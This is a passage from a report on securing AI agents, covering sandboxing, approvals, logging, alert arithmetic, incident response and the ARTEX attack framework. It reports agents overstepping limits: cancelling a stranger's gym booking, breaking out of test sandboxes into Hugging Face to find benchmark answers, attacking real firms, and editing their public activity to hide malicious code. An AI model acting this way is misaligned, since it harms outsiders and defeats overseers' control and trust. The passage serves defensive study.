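An agent acts through the tools connected to it. The agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, so that a call to anything else fails. They also recommend deny lists, which are weaker because they block only what somebody thought to ban. Even an allow list does little if it includes a general command line, which can do most of what the excluded tools do. A model picks tools by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that it chooses persuasively described ones more often, so they recommend plain, standard wording. Supplier checks address whether the tool itself is trustworthy.

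Isolation keeps an agent from reaching other systems. Anthropic built a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, into its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can read and write files in its working folder but cannot modify files outside it. Anthropic also tries to keep credentials out of such sandboxes so that they cannot leak, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker, as the company explains in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The agencies add that high-risk agents belong in separate domains and that isolated agents should have no write access to logs.

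Limits on outgoing connections matter most when an agent reads material from strangers. Claude Code's traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that restricts which domains the agent can contact and asks the user about new ones. An interviewee in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) used the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. With all three, a hidden instruction in a web page can make the agent send the private data to an attacker. Removing any one blocks that theft, and external communication is often the easiest to give up. An agent that summarises customer emails needs the emails and the customer records but has little reason to contact unfamiliar websites.

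### Human approval

A person should approve some actions before an agent takes them. The agencies give system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples, and they advise operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that classified its own actions could in effect approve them. The agencies accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agents cost less than human reviewers, but if they all run on the same model, the same hostile text may fool them all.

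A human reviewer also has to see the actual operation, such as "delete 90 days of firewall records on 200 machines", because a summary like "clean up the firewall logs" makes it sound routine. The reviewer must be someone other than the person who made the request. A coding assistant that asks its own user for permission guards against the assistant's mistakes but not against a dishonest user.

### The confused deputy

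In the confused deputy problem, a low-privileged user gets a high-privileged agent to do something the user isn't allowed to do. The problem arises because the system that receives the agent's request usually identifies only the agent, so it doesn't check the user's permissions. If a user asks the agent to delete a file, for example, the system will delete it if the agent has permission, even if the user doesn't.

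The log then records that the update agent deleted a file at 10.42. The entry is accurate, and it looks legitimate because the agent had a valid identity and acted within its permissions. The name of the person who asked is in the agent's conversation history, if the operator kept one. Anomaly detection tools do not help much either, because they compare activity with what is normal for that identity, and deleting files may be normal for a maintenance agent.

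The usual remedy is to pass the requester's identity along with the request and to allow only what both the requester and the agent are permitted to do. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it should read only those of the person asking. This gets harder when agents delegate to other agents, because each has to pass on the original requester's identity. The agencies want every such grant of permission to be recorded and to have an expiry time.

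Checking who made a request does not stop prompt injection. A finance director might ask an agent to process the morning's email, and one message might contain hidden instructions to pay a false invoice. If the agent follows them, its payment request carries the director's name. Both the director and the agent are allowed to approve payments, so the check passes. Requiring a person to approve the payment could still catch the fraud.

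### The update agent, step by step

Suppose the company in the agencies' update-agent example had all of these controls when the malicious employee asked the agent to install the patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent would install the patch, then send a request to delete the logs.

| Control | Effect on the deletion request |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Passes, because the agent is genuine |
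| Short-lived credential | Passes if it covers the whole file system, fails if it covers only software folders |
| Permission check at each call | Fails, because the employee may not alter logs |
| Approved tool list | Passes if the agent has a command line, fails if it has only an installer |
| Isolation | Fails, because the agent has no write access to logs |
| Limits on outgoing connections | No effect, because the deletion sends nothing outside |
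| Human approval | Waits until a reviewer accepts or rejects it |

If the agent's credential is too broad, as in the agencies' example, the permission check still stops it from deleting the logs. The check runs after the agent requests the deletion but before any file changes, and the patch stays installed.

If that check is the only control missing, the deletion still fails, because the agent's environment is isolated and cannot write to the logs. But the resulting file system error shows only that the agent tried, whereas a refusal at the permission check can also identify the employee. If isolation is missing too, the request goes to a reviewer, because the agencies advise operators to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person approves it. In the agencies' example, the agent had write access to the whole file system, nobody checked the requester and nobody reviewed the deletion.

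The permission check also needs rules written for every kind of action the agent performs. An ordinary employee isn't allowed to install software on everybody's devices, so a strict rule that both parties need permission would block the patch as well as the deletion. The operator would need a more specific rule, for example that anyone may trigger an approved patch but only the IT group may touch logs.

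### The gym-booking agent

One case involved a permission check missing from somebody else's system. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, was experimenting with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model act as a personal agent. He asked his agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes that filled up quickly. Bird first described the episode earlier in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), and it became widely known in August after ABC News reported it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

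The agent found that it could book classes well outside the normal window because the gym enforced the limit only on the screen that customers see. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third, and explained this as a test of the booking software (The Indian Express, *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*). *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent as saying that the software had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". Bird told the agent to undo the removal, but it could not.

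The gym's software never checked whose reservation the agent was cancelling, and Bird could not add that check. A separate identity and a short-lived credential would not have helped, because the agent was using the booking system as Bird's agent. Nor would a limit on outgoing connections, because the agent had to reach the gym's system to book anything. On Bird's side, a tool that could book and cancel only in his own name could have worked, as could a rule that the agent ask before cancelling anything. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human review in its notice of 11 August, particularly where agents deal with outside services or other users.

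### When AI companies' own agents got out

AI companies have far more expertise in containing agents than Bird did, yet in 2026 several reported that their own agents had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's case began during training. The company runs model-written code in sandboxes, many without internet access. The sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted itself, so that models could install software. Artifactory could download from the internet.

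OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving messages there, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between many of them. On 26 May an agent got Artifactory to send a request to an internet address on its behalf. The network rules barred the agent but let Artifactory through, so this was a confused deputy attack with the agent as the low-privileged user.

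In late June agents became administrators of Artifactory by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed access tokens, a process that keeps credentials short-lived. OpenAI finished rebuilding the service by 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day. On 10 July one agent found 14 working credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had left exposed online. Within two days agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the test of exploit-writing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By the time an alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, agents had also taken over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

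The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had not needed to escape, because a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built by the outside testing firm Irregular, connected to the internet. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but did not specify which systems it could attack.

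Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

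At first Anthropic blamed how the tests were run more than the models. It revised this view in a later assessment, where it also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It now thinks its models reasoned selectively towards the conclusion that the internet was simulated, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be true, since even a model inclined to do harm could not have reached these organisations from a closed network.

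Meta reported a similar incident in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and not a sandbox escape. One supplier's mistake had therefore exposed outsiders to both companies' models.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, with Mythos 5 taking 17 of the 19 recorded actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking the other two. That rate, about 8%, is a better guide to how often such behaviour occurs than the companies' searches for their worst cases, but only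 for agents on a hacking task with some safety filters off.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also switched off safeguards that their customers normally get. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. Ordinary operators should therefore expect fewer incidents than these tests produced, but incidents can still happen, as Bird's did after a request for a gym class.

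Both companies then tightened their networks. OpenAI is building controls so that no single compromised program can open a route to the internet. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, and requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access.

### Phased deployment and the low-risk rule

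The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent starts with little access and gains more as the operator learns how it behaves. An update agent might begin by listing devices that lack a patch, without being able to change them. It could then install patches on a few test machines, with a person approving each one. Later it could patch ordinary laptops without approval, while servers still needed a human decision. Operators should keep evaluating the agent and reduce its access after failures. A good record in one phase is only partial evidence of how the agent will behave in the next, because it has never had the new access.

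Many organisations had already gone well past the agencies' rule that agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to a Gravitee survey reported by Dagens PS, the average organisation runs about 37 agents, and more than half of all deployed agents have no security monitoring or logging. Gravitee has a commercial interest in such findings, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Coding agents that change a company's software unsupervised are hard to call low-risk, but Fortune (2026) reports that their ability to work unsupervised made them among the first AI products that companies would pay meaningful money for.

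The agencies are right to be cautious, because an agent that has passed its tests may still do irreversible damage. An operator that starts with trivial tasks discovers the agent's odd behaviour while mistakes do little harm. The agencies also suggest that an organisation consider simplifying or dropping a low-value process before giving it to an agent.

But an agent is useful largely because of what it can reach, and the agencies know this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote on 24 July that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. This hope is hard to reconcile with the rule about non-sensitive tasks, because an agent that investigates intrusions has to see sensitive systems. If operators followed the rule, they would also have little need for the guide's advice on approving high-stakes actions.

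The gym case suggests that the rule sorts agents by the wrong criterion. Booking a class is a low-risk, non-sensitive task, and the harm came from what the agent could do while completing it. A better test is the worst action that the agent's access permits. By that test, an agent that reads confidential files but cannot send or change anything may be safer than one that books gym classes with unrestricted access to the booking system. The agencies come close to this test when they write that an agent's risk depends on its permissions and the actions it may take.

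### What the limits cost

Human approval becomes less reliable the more an operator depends on it. Someone who sees a hundred prompts a day, nearly all harmless, soon approves them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Isolation can reduce the number of prompts, because an agent that cannot touch anything outside its sandbox does not need to ask before each step inside it. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. That figure measures interruptions, not how many bad requests people approved before or after the change.

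With fewer permission prompts, people also review less of what the system does inside the boundary. A commentator quoted by InfoQ (2025) described the web version of Claude Code as effectively a sandboxed copy of the tool running with its permission prompts off. The setting that turns them off has "dangerously" in its name, but the arrangement is reasonable if the boundary holds and the sandbox contains nothing valuable, such as the only copy of a company's code.

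Automated reviewers can also reduce the number of actions people have to check. Anthropic found that the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the company's first three incidents. Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but one miss is reason enough to keep a person reviewing irreversible actions.

Isolation slows work down too. In July OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and announced their return on 31 August. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro. These delays and staff moves came from repairing containment after it had failed, which is probably the most disruptive time to do it. Neither company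 gave a figure for the day-to-day burden of the new limits.

Operators also need to retest the boundaries whenever the model improves. Anthropic wrote in May that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An operator that upgrades its model without changing the sandbox may therefore have weaker containment, even if the new model is better behaved.

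## Watching the system and responding to attacks

Isolation and permissions sometimes fail, as they did at OpenAI in July, so an operator also needs to notice when something gets past them. It has to watch its own AI system, which may do harm because of a mistake, a hostile email or a dishonest user. It also has to watch the surrounding network, where intruders look for passwords and exposed servers and may not care whether the organisation uses AI. Security teams already know the records used to detect intruders, such as sign-ins and network traffic, but for many of them, records of what a model read and did are new.

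### What to record about an agent

In their joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask operators to log users' prompts and the agent's tool calls, memory use, reasoning, decisions and actions, along with every change to its identity or privileges. Suppose a support agent emails a list of customers to a stranger. The tool call shows that the email went out. The prompt shows whether an employee asked for it, and the documents the agent read may contain hidden instructions. If neither explains the email, the instruction may have been stored in the agent's memory a week earlier. The privilege log shows when the agent gained permission to email outsiders.

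Investigators can't make up for missing records by running the agent again, because it may act differently the second time.

The agencies also recommend software that flags gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. For example, an agent might write that it will check the status of a ticket, then export the whole customer table. Comparing the two catches mistakes and clumsy manipulation, but an agent that conceals its purpose can write a plausible reason for almost anything. The agencies therefore want several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against the system's logs. If the agent reports that it ran the tests, the test server should have a record of the run.

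An agent's transcript is also incomplete, because its tools may take actions that the agent's monitoring does not cover. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK agency's advice of 20 August asks operators to keep access logs, proxy records and network traffic from the sandbox alongside the transcripts. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are there to watch, and labelling an agent's outgoing traffic so that outsiders can tell whose it is.

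All this produces a lot of text, much of it repetitive, and the agencies admit that useful signals are hard to extract from it. An operator could keep the short factual entries, such as tool calls and privilege changes, for years and delete the reasoning text after a few weeks, but it would then lack that text when investigating an incident discovered after the deletion.

### What the provider can see

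A provider that rents out access to its model can check each request for misuse and also compare requests across customers. If forty accounts send nearly the same request for help breaking into banks, only the provider can notice. Anthropic identified several misuse campaigns in 2025, including the espionage campaign that an AI agent orchestrated. Some researchers doubt that this campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic has the conversation records.

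The provider sees the model's output, such as a request to delete a file, but not what happens in the operator's systems, so it can't check whether the operator's software carried out the request or whose file it was. The operator has those facts but knows nothing about the provider's other customers, and some providers show it only a summary of the model's reasoning. If an operator hosts an open-weight model, it sees all the text and the model's developer sees none of it.

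The Hugging Face break-in shows that each company involved in an attack may know only part of what happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the timeline Willison published, OpenAI began revoking credentials on 19 July after finding that its agents had attacked its own package manager. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke the Hugging Face credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

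Companies can share information about attackers before an incident occurs. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the company watched the infrastructure of known attackers and passed its findings to OpenAI, which could then look for the same attackers on its platform. This works only if the attackers use a provider that takes part in the sharing.

### From an event to containment

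In an invented example, a company's AI support agent reads a customer's message containing hidden instructions to collect other customers' addresses. At 14.03 the agent queries the customer database for a record unrelated to the ticket.

The database writes a log entry with the time, the agent's identity, the person the agent is acting for, the record it requested and the result. Having the database write the entry matters because an agent's account of its own actions is only as reliable as the agent. A copy reaches the logging platform within seconds.

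The platform compares the entry with a baseline, a description of normal activity based on past entries. Over the past month the agent has read about 40 records an hour and never more than 70, so the operator has set the alert at 100. The platform also applies fixed rules. For example, the agent may not open a record without an open ticket.

The rule triggers an alert on the first stolen record. The baseline triggers one only after the agent has read 100, which might take a few seconds or most of an hour. But a baseline can catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. A sale that triples the number of tickets will set off a false alarm, and the baseline will miss an agent that leaks five addresses an hour. If an intruder was already active while the platform was learning the baseline, the platform will treat the intruder's activity as normal.

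The alert suspends the agent's access to the database but leaves the rest of its work running. The guide recommends such automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. A person then reads the transcript, finds the hidden instructions and works out what else the agent may have touched.

Most of the delay in responding to a real incident can come before the alert. Agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing on the open internet began unsanctioned activity on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. The institute had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. It thinks such monitoring could have flagged or blocked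 the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it.

### Keeping the logs out of reach

An intruder who gains administrator access to a machine can delete the logs stored on it, and so can an agent with write access to them, like the update agent that cleaned up the firewall logs. CISA's alert of 30 November advises organisations to collect their security and operational logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk, a US news outlet covering government technology.

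Typically, each machine sends a copy of every event to the logging platform as it happens, through an account that can add entries but can't change or remove them. The platform's administrators use accounts that don't exist on the main network, so a password stolen there won't give access to the platform. Some platforms also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints from that point on.

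AI agents have already tried to hide what they did. In the UK incident, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody publicly challenged it. This happened on GitHub, a public code-sharing website, but an agent with write access to its operator's logs could do the same there.

A separate platform protects only the log entries that reach it, and an intruder can switch off the software that sends them. CISA therefore lists disabled security tools among the signs to watch for. If a server that normally reports every minute stops reporting, that should raise an alert. The platform also needs strict limits on who can read it, because logged prompts and retrieved documents contain personal data and sometimes passwords.

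### Why most alerts are false

If attacks are rare, most alerts will be false, even with a good monitor. Suppose an operator's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the monitor catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.5 malicious calls and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

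In general, if there are *m* malicious calls and *h* harmless ones, and the monitor flags a share *d* of the malicious calls and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

*dm* / (*dm* + *fh*).

Here *h* is about 100,000 times *m*, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would add only half a true alert a day. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless call in 105,000. At five minutes per alert, reading the original monitor's alerts would take about 84 hours a day, or the full shifts of ten or eleven people.

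A second check helps a great deal. It examines only the calls the first check flagged, so it can be slower and more expensive, such as a larger model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose it also catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the first check's.

| Invented example, per day | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
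| Malicious calls flagged | 9.5 | about 9 |
| Harmless calls flagged | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Malicious calls missed | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Reading time at five minutes each | 84 hours | about 1.6 hours |

The operator pays for this by missing about one malicious call a day instead of one every two days.

The result depends heavily on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check is a similar model reading the same text, it will probably flag many of the same harmless calls. If it repeated even half of the first check's false alarms, about 500 would remain. The network log is therefore a better second check on a transcript than another reading of it.

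Counting attacks instead of calls also helps. If all ten malicious calls belong to one attack, the operator only needs to catch one to find the rest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model separates security signals from daily noise, and the company found the break-in by linking several of those signals. Such a model reads text that attackers may have written, so prompt injection can affect it too. For that reason, it should be able to rank alerts but not delete them.

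### ARTEX and the attackers' agents

The FBI's alert of 13 November concerned ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework that began as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find flaws. CISA's alert two weeks later named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but others had already copied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the security company Infrawatch has found more than 130 variants.

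The person running ARTEX sets a target and a goal, and a model breaks the goal into objectives that the software can verify. A planner agent then reads a shared record of the attack's findings and issues short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with ordinary hacking tools and add what they find to the record, which the planner uses to choose the next step. The cycle continues until the attack reaches its goal or a set limit, and then a reporter agent writes up the results. This account comes from Microsoft's analysis of 25 November, as summarised in @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, a Japanese technology news report.

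ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users choose one. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI examined copies controlled by attackers and found that they most often used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, fairly low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models, so the attackers chose Chinese models by preference and not because of a technical requirement.

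ARTEX can use open-weight models, including ones whose users have removed the refusals, so no single provider's safeguards contain it and no single company's records show all of its activity (Infobae, *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques*, 2026). It can also switch automatically to another provider or key when it reaches a usage limit, so each provider sees only part of an attack.

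ARTEX is widely used, although the counts measure different things. The FBI cited more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles (the dashboards used to run it) that anyone could reach over the internet in early November. Shivam, in *ARTEX explained*, reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted the dashboard, 1,608 of them publicly accessible. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and consoles behind firewalls aren't counted.

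Cases with victims are better evidence of harm. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal data on about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks that mostly used ARTEX and took about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Microsoft names six groups that have added ARTEX to their tools, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group known for breaking into American telephone companies. One of the six, Storm-0940, used it in the compromise of the software supplier ConnectWise.

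The FBI found that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives two of Microsoft's measurements. Storm-0940 tried common passwords across many Microsoft 365 accounts, with more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and a peak of 2,900 a minute. In another case, an agent went from searching GitHub for exposed secrets to taking data from a company's cloud key store in five minutes. These are notable cases, and neither the FBI nor Microsoft has published a typical time for intrusions.

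Attacks like these are noisy. Even at its peak rate, Storm-0940 would have needed 52 minutes to make 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, and anybody counting failures could have spotted the attack within the first minute. The UK's NCSC wrote on 24 November that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed". Attackers often change their internet addresses and the labels that identify their software, so blocking known addresses achieves little. But these changes don't hide bursts of varied requests or rapid retries. The FBI also advises watching for unexpected changes to credentials or privileges and for large transfers of data.

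This advantage may not last. The NCSC expects that developers may design later frameworks for stealth, and *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a report from the policy think tank IAPS, predicts that agentic attacks will be far harder to detect than traditional ones. An attacker who spread 151,000 guesses over three months would average little more than one a minute, but would lose the speed that now worries the agencies.

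Decoys can also catch a slower attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises planting honeytokens, such as fake passwords, in places no legitimate user would go. The false-alarm rate is therefore close to zero, as the arithmetic above shows it needs to be. Operators can also use decoys to monitor their own agents. For example, a fake customer record with no ticket attached should never appear in a support agent's tool calls.

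@IT reports that Microsoft saw precise detection and less attack traffic after deploying decoys, and Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents at work in October, including some stealing keys to AI models. Backup software and security scanners may set decoys off unless the operator exempts them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that decoys will have to change as attackers' frameworks change.

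### Stopping an attack and recovering

CISA asks organisations to designate, before an attack begins, the people who may contain it. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline still takes an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance drew partly on a briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had suffered these attacks. It found that the hardest gaps were organisational, such as approval chains that need a person's signature and response teams set up for one incident at a time.

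The authority to act has to be specific to be useful during an overnight incident. For instance, the engineer on duty might be free to suspend any agent without asking, but need to get approval with one phone call before taking the payment system offline. The NCSC wants a named person or group to be responsible for each agent's activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

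The NCSC also wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. Closing the agent's program may not be enough, because the agent may have created helper agents or started scripts that run without it. The NCSC therefore suggests also cutting network access and the connection to the model. No agent can decide on its next step without a model, and any scripts that keep running can do much less once they are offline.

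Responders should preserve evidence before they clean up. Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, and reinstalling it erases most of the rest. They should isolate the machine, copy its state along with the agent's transcript and stored memory, and only then shut it down. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) lists records to keep, including sign-in and audit records from Microsoft's identity service and "previously configured" telemetry on calls to its cloud interface. This telemetry must be switched on before an attack for there to be a log to keep. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, so it could use AI agents to work through them and reconstruct the attack.

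CSA Singapore's advisory asks organisations to detect and respond to compromised credentials "within minutes rather than hours". To revoke an agent's credentials, the operator has to cancel its keys, any open sessions, and any permissions it has passed to other agents. The operator also has to look for credentials that the attacker created. In one ARTEX case that Microsoft described, the attackers added new credentials to an application and gave it the global administrator role, so cancelling the password they first stole would not have ended their access.

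An operator may have to roll back both the agent and its work. The guide recommends keeping earlier versions of the agent so that the operator can return to known-good behaviour. Those versions need to include the agent's memory, because an agent that has stored a hostile instruction will read it again after a restart. To undo the agent's actions, the operator needs backups that the agent couldn't reach. Some actions are irreversible, such as sending customer data to a stranger.

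Rehearsals show whether these measures work. CISA and the joint guide both call for organisations to test their plans, and the guide specifically mentions practising for a compromised agent. A useful drill is to suspend an agent's credentials without warning during a quiet period and time how long the agent takes to stop working. The drill may also reveal that other systems, such as payroll, use the same credentials. Organisations that rely on outside help should arrange it in advance, because Legal 500 warns that specialist firms can be hard to get during a surge of attacks.

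### Is a human response too slow?

John Harmon, a vice president at the security company Elastic, argues that defenders "can't answer machine-speed intrusions with only human-speed processes". Elastic sells software for this purpose, but Microsoft's five-minute case independently supports the claim, since nobody could have read an alert, discussed it and approved a response in that time. Elastic's own research found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

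In the cases involving operators' own agents, though, slow reactions were less of a problem than failing to notice the agents' behaviour or to treat it as serious. The UK institute contained its agents in about an hour, but only after nobody had noticed them for three days. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

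In June the monitoring raised an alert, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. An automatic stop tied to that alert would have prevented the break-in at OpenAI. But suspicious activity is expected in a test that asks models to hack, so stopping automatically on every such alert would have made the tests hard to run.

By the earlier arithmetic, an operator that automatically shut something down on every alert from the first check would do so about 1,000 times a day, nearly always by mistake. With both checks, it would still make about ten mistakes a day. If each mistake suspends one agent for ten minutes, the operator loses 100 minutes of an agent's work a day, which is a small loss. If each takes the payment system down for an hour, customers can't pay for ten hours a day.

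Security measures have themselves caused serious damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike broke millions of computers, according to Futurum Group's *So This Is How AIs Attack*. Even a justified shutdown disrupts services. The European Commission had to shut down its human resources platform and a medical reimbursement system because of an ARTEX attack, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that in hospitals and industrial plants the wrong defensive action "can be as disruptive as the attack itself".

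Attackers can also exploit automatic defences. Suppose a company locks an account for a day after five failed sign-ins. An attacker who can generate 2,900 failures a minute could lock out 580 employees a minute without guessing any password correctly. A short delay after each failure slows the attacker and makes a real employee wait only a few seconds.

How easily people can undo a response therefore matters more than how quickly the attack moves. Software can suspend one agent's credential, slow down a burst of requests or cut off one laptop immediately, because an employee can reverse these steps if the alert was false. Shutting down a hospital's records system or wiping a server needs a human decision, which an organisation can speed up by agreeing in advance who makes it and on what evidence. Legal 500 also suggests automating or pre-authorising some containment steps, with safeguards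 and oversight. Even a quick human decision would probably have come too late in the five-minute case, so the better defence was to keep the secret off GitHub. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's NCSC said after the summer's incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

The NCSC also doubts that defenders can simply copy the attackers' automation. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Defenders have to keep the business running, while attackers can risk breaking things, and Chismon sees the obstacles as mostly organisational. The agency has published a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can first automate the least risky actions, which often only advise a person.

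Even an action labelled low-risk can do harm. For example, blocking a network route that seems unused could cut off an important customer who connects that way once a quarter. Chismon wants research into whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use. Until somebody can do that reliably, a person has to judge whether a block is safe, and will sometimes get it wrong.

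## Patching faster

Patching closes some of the ways an attacker can get into a system, while monitoring helps once the attacker is inside. A patch is a change to a program, often only a few lines of code, that fixes a fault. Security patches fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make software do something its owner never intended. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have an identifier called a CVE number, so that different organizations can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

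### Why a fix starts a race

A patch protects the organisations that install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a program lets employees name the reports it prints, and an update adds a check that rejects names containing a semicolon. An attacker can compare the two versions and find the new check. On many systems a semicolon separates one command from the next, so the old version probably passed the name straight to the operating system, which would have run any command placed after the semicolon. The attacker tries this on a private copy of the old version until it works, then searches the internet for organisations that have not updated.

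Comparing the old and patched versions is easy for open-source software, because anyone can read the changed lines. For commercial software, the attacker has to compare compiled programs, which is slower and used to take a specialist. Language models can help in both cases by explaining what a change prevents and by writing and debugging an exploit for the old version. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, thinks AI has made it cheaper to turn a patch into a working attack, according to Ezra and Zhang's *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (2026), a post on an investment firm's site.

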